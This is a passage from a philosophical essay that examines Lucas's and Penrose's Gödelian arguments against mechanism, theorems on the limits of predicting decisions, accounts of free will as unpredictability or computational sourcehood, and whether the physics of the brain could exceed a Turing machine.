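Step 4 is the weak point. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if the system is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true, and the machine can prove this conditional too. The mathematician does better than the machine only if she knows that the system is consistent. The philosophers Hilary Putnam and Paul Benacerraf made this objection.

Most mathematicians are confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent. But the system in Lucas's argument has to include everything the mathematician could ever prove, and experts have been wrong about much simpler systems. The German logician Gottlob Frege spent years deriving arithmetic from what he took to be laws of logic, until Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 to point out that they led to a contradiction.

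Lucas replied that the second theorem only prevents a system from proving its own consistency by its own formal rules, whereas a person can also use informal arguments. He thought that we must assume we are consistent to think at all, and that we can decide to be consistent by withdrawing one half of any contradiction we find. But we could do this every time without knowing that no contradictions remain.

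He later added that the mathematician can take the mechanist's word that the machine is consistent. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, and no sane person asserts them all, so a mechanist who offers a machine as a model of the mind implies that it is consistent. This works against someone who specifies a machine and vouches for it. But a mechanist might say only that the evidence suggests the brain is some machine, without specifying which. Feferman calls this the mechanist's "empirical defense" and thinks no Gödelian argument has overcome it.

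Looking back in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (2003), Lucas was encouraged that his critics disagreed about where his argument fails. He said each of them accepted the points that the others attacked. That is weak evidence in his favour, since an argument can have more than one fault.

### Penrose and the program nobody could check

The British mathematician and physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in his 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind* and developed it in *Shadows of the Mind* in 1994. He was mainly concerned with the methods mathematicians share, not with any one person's mind. His 1994 version uses the halting problem, which makes the proof much shorter.

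Suppose that mathematicians use a program, A, to establish that certain Turing machines never halt on certain inputs. Given the numbers q and n, A halts only if machine q never halts on input n. A is therefore sound, meaning that it never gives a false verdict, though it may run for ever without giving one.

If we always give A the same number twice, its behaviour depends on a single number. Some Turing machine, number k, therefore does on any input n exactly what A does on the pair n and n. On input k, it does what A does on the pair k and k, so if A halted on that pair, machine k would halt on k. But A halts on that pair only if machine k never halts on k, which is a contradiction. A therefore never halts on the pair k and k, so we know that machine k never halts on k, which A cannot establish.

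Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not discover mathematical truths by using an algorithm that they could know to be sound. The philosopher David Chalmers accepts this conclusion in *Minds, Machines, And Mathematics* (1995), but he denies that it threatens artificial intelligence, because we might be using a sound algorithm without being able to know that it is sound.

Benacerraf had raised a similar possibility against Lucas in 1967, that each of us may be a Turing machine but unable to find out which one. If scientists gave a mathematician a program as complicated as her brain and told her that it captured all her mathematical reasoning, she could in principle write down its Gödel sentence. But the program would not look like a neat list of axioms, and studying it might not tell her whether everything it produces is true.

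She might trust both the scientists and her own reasoning, and infer that the program is sound. Chalmers argues that this would not be paradoxical. She would be relying on evidence from brain scans, and Gödel's theorem limits only what the program could prove from its own resources.

Penrose finds it implausible that mathematics rests on an algorithm we could never recognise as sound. Our ancestors had no use for advanced set theory, so he doubts that natural selection could have given them an algorithm capable of it. He thinks selection favoured a general capacity to understand things, and that this capacity is not computational. But selection could instead have favoured a computational one. Writing is far too recent for natural selection to have produced a special ability to read, yet people learn to read using abilities that evolved for other purposes.

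He also argues that if AI researchers ever built a robot mathematician, they would know the procedures they had used. The robot could learn these procedures too, and so work out what formal system it corresponded to. But someone can know how engineers trained a program without knowing whether everything it will assert is true.

### Penrose's revised argument

*Shadows of the Mind* also contains a new argument, which most of its reviewers overlooked. It was meant to avoid the objection that nobody could recognise the right program or see that it was sound. A mathematician who considers some formal system, F, can reason as follows:

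1. Suppose that F captures all my mathematical reasoning.
2. My reasoning is sound, so F must be sound. If I add to F the statement "F captures my reasoning", the larger system, F+, must be sound too, because I have added only something true.
3. The Gödel sentence of F+ is therefore true.
4. By Gödel's theorem, F+ cannot prove that sentence.
5. But I have just established it, using only my own reasoning and the supposition that F captures it. This is exactly what F+ contains, so F+ can prove the sentence after all.
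6. This is a contradiction, so F does not capture my reasoning.

The mathematician only has to suppose, not know, that F captures her reasoning. From that supposition she deduces that F is sound, without having to study F. If the argument works, even brain scans could not reveal that she is F.

Chalmers thought this much better than the earlier arguments, but he eventually found a flaw in the assumption that a mathematician knows her own reasoning is sound. This assumption leads to a contradiction whether or not a formal system captures her reasoning. Let H be the sentence "I do not believe H", where "believe" means believe with complete certainty. A mathematician who is certain that she is sound can reason that if she believed H, she would believe something false. Since she is sound, she does not believe H. But this is H itself, so she concludes that H is true. She now believes H, which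 makes it false.

This reasoning does not depend on her being a machine, so an uncomputable mind that was certain of its own soundness would run into the same trouble. Penrose's argument may therefore reach a contradiction because she claimed to know she was sound, not because she supposed she was F. This also counts against Lucas, who thought a mind could properly assert its own consistency.

Penrose (1996) replied that a thinker can safely trust herself if she restricts her certainties to claims that a particular Turing machine does or does not halt. H is not such a claim, but the Gödel sentence of F+ is. He imagined a being that correctly judges every claim of this kind and knows that it does. The idea of such a being is not contradictory, though no Turing machine could be one.

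The restriction may remove something that the argument needs. The mathematician has to rely on conclusions such as "if F captures my reasoning, then this machine never halts", which are partly about her own reasoning and not just about a Turing machine. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument*, similarly thinks that the argument seems to use unrestricted notions of truth and knowability, which would make its premises inconsistent. The usual ways of restricting those notions either spoil the reasoning or bring in assumptions that a mechanist can reject.

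*Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (Feferman 1995) also lists technical mistakes in Penrose's book. For example, Penrose wrote that adding a consistent system's Gödel sentence to its axioms always produces another consistent system. Feferman's counterexample starts with Peano arithmetic and adds the false axiom that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. The resulting system is consistent because Peano arithmetic cannot disprove that axiom. But the new system's Gödel sentence implies that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so adding this sentence produces a contradiction.

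Penrose accepted the corrections. Feferman did not think the mistakes were enough to refute the argument. He agreed with Penrose that a computational model of the mind is extremely implausible, but he thought Gödel's theorem did not support this view.

### Machines that make mistakes

In 1947 Turing had replied differently, saying that a machine cannot be both infallible and intelligent, but that the theorems place no limit on how intelligent it might be if it is not expected to be infallible. Mathematicians are fallible too. In 1879, for example, Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and no one pointed out its flaw in print until 1890.

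Putnam suggested to Lucas that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas answered that an inconsistent system proves everything, whereas people are selective about what they assert and retract contradictions when they notice them. He concluded that people are fallible but not fundamentally inconsistent. He thought a machine that made mistakes and corrected them would still be subject to Gödel's theorem.

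However, a computer that makes a mistake does not have to output everything that follows from it. Its circuits could work perfectly while a program running on them printed "2 + 2 = 5", and the program might never derive anything further. Likewise, if a computer could simulate Kempe's brain, it could calculate the firing of every neuron correctly while the simulated Kempe made his mistake.

It is also doubtful that a machine that corrects its mistakes is subject to the same limit. Suppose a program is asked whether a given Turing machine halts. It first answers "never halts", then runs the machine and changes its answer to "halts" if the machine does. The program changes each answer at most once, and its final answer is always right, although no Turing machine can compute the halting function in the usual sense. However, the program usually cannot determine which of its answers are final,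 and its first answer is only a guess, whereas mathematicians want proofs. Still, the example shows that a machine can eventually be right about questions that no infallible machine could always answer.

Penrose replied that mathematicians can correct their errors, and that he was interested in the ideal standard by which they do so. He conceded that it might seem "not unreasonable" for actual mathematicians to be computational even if this ideal is not. But he asked how merely computational beings could get closer to an ideal that lies beyond computation. The program that changes its answers suggests one way, because it gets ever closer to an uncomputable function by following very simple rules.

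This concession matters for the parity argument, which is about actual brains. A real mathematician proves a finite number of theorems before she dies, and some machine could print the same list. Lucas replied that what counts is what a living person could still do. He wrote that it would be easy to outwit him once he was dead, but that a machine modelling him while he was alive would have to match his potential. His reply is reasonable as a point about minds, but it compares a machine with unlimited time and memory to an equally idealised mathematician. An actual brain could be computable even if the idealised mathematician was not.

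### Gödel's more cautious conclusion

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion in a lecture to the American Mathematical Society in December 1951. He said that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine" or some diophantine problems are absolutely unsolvable. A diophantine problem asks whether an equation has a solution in whole numbers. A short proof shows, for example, that x² = 2y² has no solution in positive whole numbers. An absolutely unsolvable problem would have an answer, but no proof that a human mind could conceive would establish it.

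Suppose the things people could ever prove are exactly the theorems of one machine. If these theorems are consistent, the sentence stating that they are consistent is true but is not one of them, so nobody could ever prove it. Logicians can turn this sentence into a diophantine problem, which would then be absolutely unsolvable. So if the mind is a machine, there are absolutely unsolvable problems. The argument does not show that the mind is not a machine, and both of Gödel's alternatives could be true.

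Feferman sees much evidence that Gödel believed the mind surpasses every machine, but says Gödel knew he could not prove it. In a footnote, Gödel accepted that brain scientists might one day establish that the brain is a Turing machine, and even discover how the part that does mathematics works. The logician George Boolos, whom Feferman quotes, thought even the weaker conclusion was less clear than it looked, because it is not obvious what it means to call a mind a finite machine.

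The existence of absolutely unsolvable problems would do little to threaten free will. A woman may be unable to find out whether some enormous equation has a solution, but that does not stop her choosing whether to sign a letter.

### Finding proofs and choosing what to prove

Gödel's theorem is about which sentences a system can prove, not how anyone finds the proofs. A machine could discover theorems by going through every possible proof in order, but no mathematician works this way. Feferman wrote in 1995 that mathematicians find proofs by combining rules of thumb, insight and inspiration. He thought machines could not share the understanding this involves.

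If an AI system proved a theorem that had eluded mathematicians, and did so without an exhaustive search, this would be some evidence that machines can do what Feferman thought required human insight. The strength of the evidence would depend on how much help people gave the system and whether anyone other than its developers had checked the proof. But even a correct proof found without human help would not refute Lucas, who accepted in 1961 that machines could be far better than people at producing truths of arithmetic in many respects. He denied that a consistent machine could produce its own Gödel sentence, and no number of new theorems would show that he was wrong. A program that used a strong system of set theory could prove the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic, for example, but that is a different sentence from the program's own.

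Feferman suggests a different connection between mathematics and free will. The rules of a formal system limit what a mathematician may write next but usually allow many steps, just as the rules of chess limit a player's moves but usually allow several. Mathematicians also keep inventing new concepts. Feferman therefore proposes that a finite number of general principles might completely constrain mathematical thought while leaving open which concepts people apply them to. Mathematicians would then be partly free, just as people can choose how to move their bodies within the laws of nature.

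He admits that he has no convincing argument that people have free will, and his proposal does not provide one. A deterministic program can also choose among several steps that the rules of logic allow. If the mathematician's choice of what to prove next is free in a way that the program's is not, the difference must lie in how she chooses, which the rules of proof do not describe.

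## Limits on predicting a decision

Lucas and Penrose tried to show that minds exceed machines. Other writers have used the same mathematics to argue, more modestly, that a decision may be impossible to foresee even if fixed laws determine it and a Turing machine could simulate the brain that makes it. Some of these writers think this unpredictability explains why people feel free, and a few think it is part of what it is to be free.

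### A decider that does the opposite

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to sign a letter, and somebody hands her a card that predicts her choice. She has resolved to do the opposite of whatever the card says. The writer of the card may know exactly how she would react to either prediction, but either one would turn out to be false.

Contrariness of this kind does not require a will. An electrician could wire a lamp to stay dark when it receives the message "lit" and to light up when it receives "dark", and nobody could send that lamp a true prediction either. The predictor can avoid the difficulty by keeping the prediction secret until after the decision. Aaronson imagines that Alice writes down what Bob will do, seals it in an envelope, and lets him open it afterwards. Aaronson thinks that if her predictions were reliably right, Bob's view of himself would probably change as much as if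 he had known them in advance.

Secrecy does not help against a decider that can work out the prediction for itself. Let P be any program that is supposed to predict what other programs decide. Given the number of a program and a question, P says whether the program will answer yes or no. A programmer can use P as a component of a contrary program, R:

1. R receives the number of some program.
2. It uses its own copy of P to predict what that program would answer if the question were the program's own number.
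3. It gives the opposite answer.

R is a program, so it has a number too. Given its own number, R uses P to predict its own answer and then gives the opposite answer. P can avoid a wrong prediction only by running for ever without producing one, in which case R never gives an answer. Either way, P fails to predict R. Logicians call this a diagonal argument because, in a table with a row for every program and a column for every question, R reverses the entries on the diagonal, where each program is given its own number. The proof that no Turing machine solves the halting problem has the same form.

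The argument shows only that every predictor fails on some decider; some predictor is still right about any given decider. If P always gives a verdict, a second program can predict R correctly by running P and reversing the result. That second program has a contrary program of its own, which a third can predict, and so on. So somebody might still be able to predict the woman with the letter perfectly, provided she is not using that person's method to work out what to defy.

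### Lloyd's theorem

Lloyd applies this reasoning to any decider, meaning anything that answers yes-or-no questions by a process that a Turing machine could simulate. On his assumptions about physics, this includes dogs and people. No single procedure can take any decider and any question and report either the decider's answer or that the decider will never reach one, because such a procedure would solve the halting problem. This holds even if the deciders have random or quantum components. Many decisions may still be predictable, but no procedure can identify in advance exactly which ones.

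Real deciders have limited time. A dog that has not decided to flee by a certain moment has to fight. Lloyd therefore gives each decider a limit of T steps, where T depends on the length of the decider's description and of the question, and counts a failure to answer within that limit as a no. Every decision can then be predicted by running the decider up to its limit. But Lloyd adapts a 1965 proof by the computer scientists Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns to show that no procedure can always do this within T steps. If one could, a contrary decider could apply it to itself, as R applied P, and give the opposite answer within its own limit. Since the procedure would cover this decider too, the decider would have to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible. Any general procedure must therefore sometimes take longer than the decider whose answer it predicts.

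Lloyd concludes that predicting a decision takes at least as much effort as making it. This overstates the theorem, which shows only that a procedure meant to work for all deciders must sometimes be slow. If a manager agonises for an hour over every request for a pay rise but always refuses, her staff can predict the answer in a second. Lloyd gives a similar example from his own life. For years he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu for a long time, feel that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos, as his wife always knew he would.

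The theorem is also about the number of steps, not the time they take, so a computer that took each step a thousand times faster than the decider could finish first even if it needed more steps. It might not need many more. Aaronson points out that a program allowed slightly more than n² steps, where n is the length of the input, can simulate any program that takes n² steps. Alice therefore needs only a little more computing power than Bob to predict him. Bob would have more trouble predicting himself, because simulating his whole deliberation would take him at least as long as deliberating.

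### Feeling free

Lloyd turns these results into a "Turing test for free will", which deciders give to themselves:

1. Am I a decider, something that takes in what a decision requires, processes it and produces the result?
2. Do I decide by a process that a Turing machine could simulate?
3. Can I model, at least partly, my own behaviour and that of other deciders?
4. Can I predict my own decisions beforehand?

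Lloyd thinks a decider that truthfully answers yes to the first three questions and no to the fourth is likely to believe it has free will. He adds that anyone who answers yes to all four is lying. But most people can predict some of their decisions, such as whether they will have coffee at breakfast, so the fourth question has to be about all of a decider's decisions.

A thermostat makes decisions but fails the test for free will, since it has only two internal states and cannot model anything. Lloyd thinks that a smartphone's operating system seems to meet all the criteria, and that it need not be conscious to do so. It decides which apps run and when to interrupt them, it can run any program if it has enough memory, and it has to keep track of its own memory use. Lloyd imagines asking one whether it knows beforehand what it will decide, and it answers that it has to run its algorithms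 to find out.

This argument gives little reason why a system that cannot foresee its decisions would believe they are free. An operating system keeps a record of its memory, but there is no sign that any existing one has beliefs about its will. Blum and Blum also deny that unpredictability produces the feeling of freedom. They think the feeling comes from recognising that one has options and must keep deliberating to choose among them. Everyday experience supports their view. People cannot predict when they will next sneeze, yet sneezing does not feel free, and someone who knows she will order coffee can still feel that she is choosing it.

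Blum and Blum's example is the Conscious Turing Machine, a mathematical model of a mind with many specialised processors. At each clock tick, every processor enters a small piece of information into a competition. The winning piece goes into a short-term memory that holds one piece at a time, and the machine broadcasts it to all the processors. Blum and Blum define the machine's conscious thoughts as whatever it broadcasts. In a chess game, it might broadcast the question of which move to make, then a suggestion, then a likely reply to that suggestion, until it settles on the move it rates highest. It can afterwards report the thoughts it broadcast, but not what its processors did without broadcasting, so a decision can seem to come from nowhere even though the machine made it.

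Whether such a machine can rightly believe in its own free will in a deterministic world, as Blum and Blum claim, depends on what it believes. It is right if it believes that it has several moves to consider and will make whichever one it judges best. But it is wrong to believe that nothing has yet settled which move that will be, because its present state and the rules have already determined the move, even though the machine can't know the result until it has done the computation.

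They also distinguish pressure from control. A machine that acts under threat of destruction still decides for itself, because it weighs the threat along with everything else. It would not if an operator had installed a processor whose submissions always won the competition.

A post on the blog Computational Complexity objects that the model captures the properties people ascribe to free will but misses the intuitive notion. Its author can imagine a computer doing the equivalent of a baby's crying, but cannot imagine it needing to be held. He attributes the difference to something like a soul, though he admits he cannot prove he has one. The objection about need resembles the earlier arguments that only a living thing has anything at stake, and it does not depend on whether anyone can predict what the baby will do.

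### Decisions without shortcuts

Lloyd's theorem covers all deciders together, so it leaves open whether any particular one can be predicted quickly. Stephen Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), suggests that human brains often can't be. Astronomers can calculate where a planet will be in a thousand years without working through the days in between. Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no such shortcut, so that predicting what it does takes as much work as carrying it out. He illustrates this with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change colour by a simple fixed rule. The pattern becomes so complicated that an observer might say the automaton "just decides" what to do next. He strongly suspects that brains are irreducible too, and that this is the origin of "the apparent freedom of human will".

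Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and computer scientist quoted in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021), replied to Wolfram that a will can appear free without being free. He also complained that Wolfram never hints that our decisions really are free. That is a little unfair, since Wolfram also writes that people who follow definite rules can "still in a meaningful way show free will". But Bringsjord's main point stands, because the chief criterion of freedom that Wolfram mentions is that we cannot readily predict what a system will do, and the automaton meets that criterion as well as we do.

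Krumm and Müller look for something closer to actual freedom. They imagine John, an emotional cook who can make thousands of different breakfasts. On some mornings he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. One night, scientists scan John and his flat in perfect detail and lock the scan in a safe with a computer that calculates what he will cook. If the computer finishes early, they can tell him, once he has decided, that witnesses saw the answer before he had thought of his wife. If it finishes late, they can open the safe after breakfast and tell him that the result depended only on the previous night's scan, so his thoughts that morning did not affect it.

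Krumm and Müller argue that John's freedom cannot depend on which of these happens, so the speed of the calculation is irrelevant. They ask instead whether the computer had to reproduce John's thoughts about his wife to predict the omelette. If it made the prediction in some unrelated way, John has reason to worry that those thoughts made no difference. But if every successful calculation has to reproduce them, he can regard them as the source of the decision, in the safe as well as in the kitchen. They call this computational sourcehood.

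They conjecture that it is common. More exactly, the conjecture is that a universal machine can reproduce the output of most other machines only by some form of step-by-step simulation. Textbook universal machines do work in this way. It is much harder to say what it would mean for all of them to, and Krumm and Müller go through four versions of the conjecture as they meet several obstacles:

- **Shortcuts.** Some machines waste their time. One might laboriously calculate an enormous prime number and then halt without printing anything. A universal machine could have a special rule for recognising this machine and halting at once, so the conjecture cannot hold for every machine.
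- **The clock.** To check that one machine contains the steps of another, an observer needs a method of reading those steps from its memory. If any method is allowed, even a machine that only counts 1, 2, 3 will pass, because the method can take the count and run the other machine for that many steps itself. Limiting how long the method may take does not solve this.
- **Encryption.** If the method has to be simple, it excludes too much. A universal machine could simulate another one step by step while keeping almost all of the simulated tape in a code that no simple method could break.

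The last version of their conjecture requires a method that preserves structure, so that similar states of the simulated machine correspond to similar states of the simulating machine. They have no exact definition of "similar" and don't settle the conjecture.

Encryption seems to be a problem for the definitions more than for the idea behind them, since an encrypted simulation of John would still go through his grief. Shortcuts are a more serious problem, because Lloyd's wife predicted his lunch order without reproducing his thoughts about the menu, yet the order was surely his own. A proof of the conjecture would also apply to computer programs, so a complicated chess program would be the source of its moves in the same sense that John is the source of his choice of breakfast. Plum, whose selfish reasoning was programmed by neuroscientists, would also be the source of his decisions in that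 sense.

### Free will as something uncomputable

Nayakar and Srikanth (2012), in *Uncomputability and free will*, start from a contrary program like R but draw the much stronger conclusion that free will is a process no Turing machine could compute, and that it comes from a part of the agent outside ordinary physics. If so, artificial intelligence cannot simulate free will. They accept that no experiment could demonstrate it.

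In one model, a person is inclined by nature towards one option but understands that another is better. A number α, between 0 and 1, measures her power to follow her understanding. If she is inclined towards an evil act but understands that a good one is better, she does the good one with probability α. For a saint α is 1, so she always does good. A conscientious criminal with an α of 0.5 does good half the time. The saint is completely predictable, but this does not count against her freedom, because her reliability comes from her strength of will.

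The saint is also a problem for their definition. They say that the pull of nature and the advice of the understanding are both computable, and so is the number 1. A Turing machine could therefore calculate everything the saint does in this model, although she has as much free will as anyone can have. The contrary program doesn't support an uncomputable will either. R defeats P, but R is an ordinary program if P is. The diagonal argument proves that the general task of predicting every program is uncomputable, not that the behaviour of any single program is.

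### Copying a brain

All these limits apply to computers as much as to brains, so Aaronson looks for one that might apply only to brains. An engineer can save the complete state of a program, copy it, run the copies on different inputs, and restore the original. If the program uses random numbers, the copies may behave differently, but the engineer can still calculate the probability of each result. Nobody knows whether a brain can be copied and predicted in this way. Future technology might overcome the practical obstacles, so Aaronson asks whether the laws of physics forbid it.

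They do forbid copying an unknown quantum state. The simplest quantum system is a qubit, such as the polarisation of a photon, and its state has the form α|0⟩ + β|1⟩, where α and β are now two numbers that describe the qubit. Measuring it gives 0 with probability |α|² or 1 with probability |β|² and generally destroys the original state, so one measurement cannot reveal α and β. A machine that copied qubits without measuring them would have to turn |0⟩ into |0⟩|0⟩ and |1⟩ into |1⟩|1⟩. But quantum processes are linear, which means that what a process does to |0⟩ and |1⟩ fixes what it does to every combination of them. The machine would therefore turn α|0⟩ + β|1⟩ into

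α|0⟩|0⟩ + β|1⟩|1⟩,

whereas two real copies would be

(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩)(α|0⟩ + β|1⟩) = α²|0⟩|0⟩ + αβ|0⟩|1⟩ + αβ|1⟩|0⟩ + β²|1⟩|1⟩.

These differ unless α or β is zero, a result known as the no-cloning theorem. The theorem concerns unknown states because someone who knows how to prepare a state can prepare it again.

If a woman's decisions depend on unknown quantum states, nobody can make an exact copy of her and see what it does. Given a full description of her quantum state and surroundings, a Turing machine could calculate the probability of everything she might do, as far as known physics goes. But the predictor lacks that description, and more computing power would not supply it. Her brain could therefore be computable and still differ in principle from a digital computer, whose state an engineer can read without disturbing it.

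Aaronson wants more than quantum chance, because he agrees that randomness does not make anyone free. He distinguishes ordinary chance from Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight. Nearly everyone would give a 50% chance that the last digit of the Dow Jones average will be even three weeks from now, but there are no agreed odds that humans will make contact with extraterrestrials within 500 years. Aaronson suggests that some qubits, which he calls "freebits", may have survived from the beginning of the universe without leaving any large-scale trace that would let a predictor work out even their probabilities. A freebit might tip a neuron into firing, and the effect might spread until it changed a decision.

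He stresses that this is speculative. The best carrier he can suggest is the faint radiation left over from the early universe, released about 380,000 years after the Big Bang. He would have to explain why the hot matter that emitted it did not already fix the probabilities. His proposal might also imply that a person deep in a mine, shielded from the radiation, would have no freedom until she came back up.

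Even if freebits exist, they may not matter to thought. A person's memories and character might depend only on features of her brain that are large enough to measure without disturbing them, such as the strengths of its synapses. A scan of those features would then copy everything important about her and leave out only noise. Aaronson regards this as an open question for neuroscience.

Aaronson also raises what he considers the most serious objection to the freebit picture. Suppose a deterministic computer program converses as well as a person, and breaks ties between equally good options by consulting the movements of a gerbil in a box. If the gerbil is unpredictable in the right way, so is the program. Disconnecting the gerbil would remove the program's supposed capacity for freedom, even though the gerbil never understood the conversation. Aaronson replies that engineers could replace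 the gerbil with another without changing the program, whereas the brain's noise may be impossible to separate from its thinking.

Engineers might one day build machines in which the noise is inseparable too. Aaronson describes research on copy-protected quantum software, which suggests that a physical object can, at least in special cases, respond to the outside world while hiding the information needed to copy it. If freedom requires being uncopyable, that rules out today's digital computers, but not every possible machine.

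### Whether a predicted choice can be free

Aaronson accepts that free will may be compatible with impersonal laws. He doubts that a person could have it if a machine predicted all her choices, or their exact probabilities, and let her check the predictions afterwards. He is not troubled by ordinary predictability, such as everyone knowing that the head of General Motors will not come to work naked tomorrow. He thinks that a machine that predicted what people ate for dinner and which socks they wore, but not their most important decisions, would weaken their sense of freedom only slightly.

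This position is hard to defend. If laws can settle what Alice does without taking away her freedom, it is unclear how someone's predicting it could take that freedom away. A prediction in a sealed envelope does not influence her choice. Aaronson could answer that her choices might help to select facts about the past that left no record, which would be impossible if a machine could read those facts beforehand. But then his case depends on freebits, and he is sceptical about them himself.

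Aaronson also thinks that there is no testable difference between a perfect predictor of a person and a second copy of her. He uses this idea to solve Newcomb's paradox, in which a predictor who has always been right offers you two closed boxes. The first contains $1,000,000 if the predictor foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing if it foresaw that you would take both. The second contains $1,000. Taking both seems certain to gain you an extra $1,000, yet the people who take only the first box end up richer. Aaronson would take only the first. He reasons that such a predictor must be running a copy of you, and since you might be that copy, your decision may determine whether the money is in the box. If he is right, a perfect prediction of Alice comes from a copy of Alice that weighed the options and chose. That raises the question of how many Alices there are, but it does not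 show that she had no choice.

Everyday cases also suggest that a predictable decision can be free. An honest judge's colleagues know what she cares about, so they can predict that she will refuse a bribe. She would be no freer if she sometimes surprised them by taking one.

Copying may matter more for the control it gives other people. Suppose a salesman could save a customer's state, try a pitch, rewind her if she declined, and try another until she bought the car. She would weigh each offer for her own reasons and remember only the last, but the salesman would have selected the outcome. Anyone running a computer program can already save, rewind and rerun it in this way. The no-cloning theorem might not protect the customer, because the salesman could rehearse on a rough copy if it reacted to his pitches much as she would.

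## Whether the physics of the brain could exceed a Turing machine

Like Searle, Paul and Patricia Churchland inferred from the Church-Turing thesis that a computer can simulate the brain. In making this argument in 1983, they assumed "with some safety" that what the brain does is computable. They later wrote that, according to Turing's results, a standard computer with enough memory and time can compute any "rule-governed" function from inputs to outputs.

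Copeland, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the thesis, replies that Turing's results imply the opposite. The function h, which is 1 if a given Turing machine halts and 0 if it doesn't, follows a definite rule, yet no Turing machine computes it. If a brain's responses followed a rule like this, scientists might be able to state the rule exactly, but no Turing machine could simulate the brain.

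The Church-Turing thesis is about what a person can calculate by rote, not about what the person's neurons can do. Copeland's objection therefore removes a bad argument that the brain is computable, but it gives no reason to think the brain is uncomputable. Whether a finished neuroscience will need functions that no Turing machine can compute depends on physics and biology, and Copeland regards the question as open.

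### Deutsch's principle and Gandy's theorem

In 1985 Deutsch proposed the physical principle that a universal computing machine working by finite means can perfectly simulate every physical system that can be realised with finite resources. Since a Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate continuous systems, he described a universal quantum computer instead and claimed, without proof, that it satisfied the principle.

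The parity argument does not need a perfect simulation of the brain. Copeland and Shagrir state a weaker thesis, that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody knows whether even this is true. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) rejects the argument from Deutsch's principle to brain simulation, partly because a modeller would have to specify the initial quantum state of about 10²⁶ interacting particles. This difficulty shows only that the simulation is infeasible.

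In 1980 Robin Gandy proved the best-known theorem supporting a physical version of the Church–Turing thesis. He considered machines that change in separate steps by fixed rules, with any number of parts working at once. He assumed that the parts have a minimum size and come in a limited number of types, and that no effect travels faster than some maximum speed. So in one step only nearby parts can affect a given part, and only a limited number of parts fit nearby. A finite table can therefore list every possible arrangement of neighbours and what happens next in each. A Turing machine can use the table to look up the parts one at a time and work out the whole machine's next state, though this takes longer.

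If the brain were a machine of this kind, it would be computable. But Gandy said his argument does not cover continuous systems, and the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane seems to vary continuously. His theorem therefore supports the computability of the brain only if small enough differences in voltage don't matter.

Even some machines that work in separate steps fall outside Gandy's theorem. If a machine took one second for its first step, and each later step took half as long as the one before, it would finish infinitely many steps within two seconds. It could solve the halting problem by writing 0, simulating the given Turing machine, and changing the 0 to 1 if that machine halted.

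Müller doubts that this would work. An infinite series of steps has no last step, so the machine's rules don't determine its state after all the steps are done. Similarly, if somebody switched a lamp on and off infinitely many times in a minute, the lamp would be on or off afterwards, but nothing about the switching would determine which. One could add a rule that whatever the machine has written stays there until the machine changes it. Müller thinks such a rule would let the machine compute impossible things, such as the highest whole number.

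General relativity seems to allow an observer to learn the outcome of an infinitely long computation in a finite time, without speeding up the computer. Time passes at different rates along different paths through space and time. According to the theory's equations, an observer near some rotating black holes could travel for a finite time by her own clock and still receive any signal that a computer elsewhere sent during an infinite time by its clock. The computer would simulate a Turing machine and send a signal if the machine halted. If the observer received no signal, she would know that the machine never halts.

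But the equations of general relativity leave out quantum effects. Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, calculated what happens when one includes them. In the simplest case, the observer gains computing time by accelerating, but quantum field theory predicts that an accelerating observer feels heat. If she can survive temperatures up to T for a time τ, the factor α by which she speeds up the computer satisfies

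ln α ≤ πTτ

in units that set the constants of nature to 1. They found similar limits in several other kinds of space-time, including ones that had seemed to allow an infinite gain. The limit still allows enormous speed-ups, but a faster Turing machine is still a Turing machine. In any case, nobody thinks that there is a black hole in the brain, so this possible exception matters only to the general thesis.

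A physical system can also have uncomputable properties and still be simulated. Some materials have a gap between their lowest possible energy and the next lowest. Toby Cubitt and his colleagues proved in 2015 that no Turing machine can always tell whether a material has this gap, even from a complete description of how its particles interact. Their proof uses artificial materials that have a gap or not depending on whether some Turing machine halts. But these materials are infinitely large, and a Turing machine can calculate the energies of any finite piece. Likewise, a Turing machine can simulate a desktop computer for any number of steps, although no Turing machine can tell for every program whether it would run for ever. A brain is finite and stops working after about a century, so results of this kind don't show that it can't be simulated.

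### Waves and neural networks with unlimited precision

Continuous systems are better candidates for uncomputable physics. In 1981 the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards studied the equation for how waves such as sound spread through three-dimensional space. They found a starting wave that a Turing machine can calculate to any required precision but that turns into one no Turing machine can calculate.

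A simplified version of their example uses spherical ripples that all reach the same point, the centre, after one second. There is one ripple for each Turing machine that eventually halts. Each ripple has two important features:

- **Its height** is smaller the higher the machine's number is and the longer the machine runs before it halts.
- **Its slope** depends only on the machine's number. For machine number n, it is 1/4ⁿ.

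A Turing machine can calculate the starting wave to any given precision by running a finite number of machines for a finite time, because the other ripples are too low to matter. But under the wave equation, the height at the centre after one second depends on the slopes of the ripples that arrive there. This height is the sum of 1/4ⁿ over every machine n that halts. Written in base 4, it has a 1 in the nth place if machine n halts and a 0 if it doesn't. A Turing machine that could calculate this height would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

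According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is an open question whether starting conditions like these are physically possible. They are impossible for sound in air, because air consists of molecules and cannot carry arbitrarily fine ripples. Even in the mathematical example, the ripple for a machine that runs for a very long time produces only an extremely narrow spike at the centre, with almost no energy. Pour-El and Richards later proved that if errors are measured by their energy, a Turing machine can calculate the wave to any accuracy. A brain could use the uncomputable part only by responding to the wave's height at a single point.

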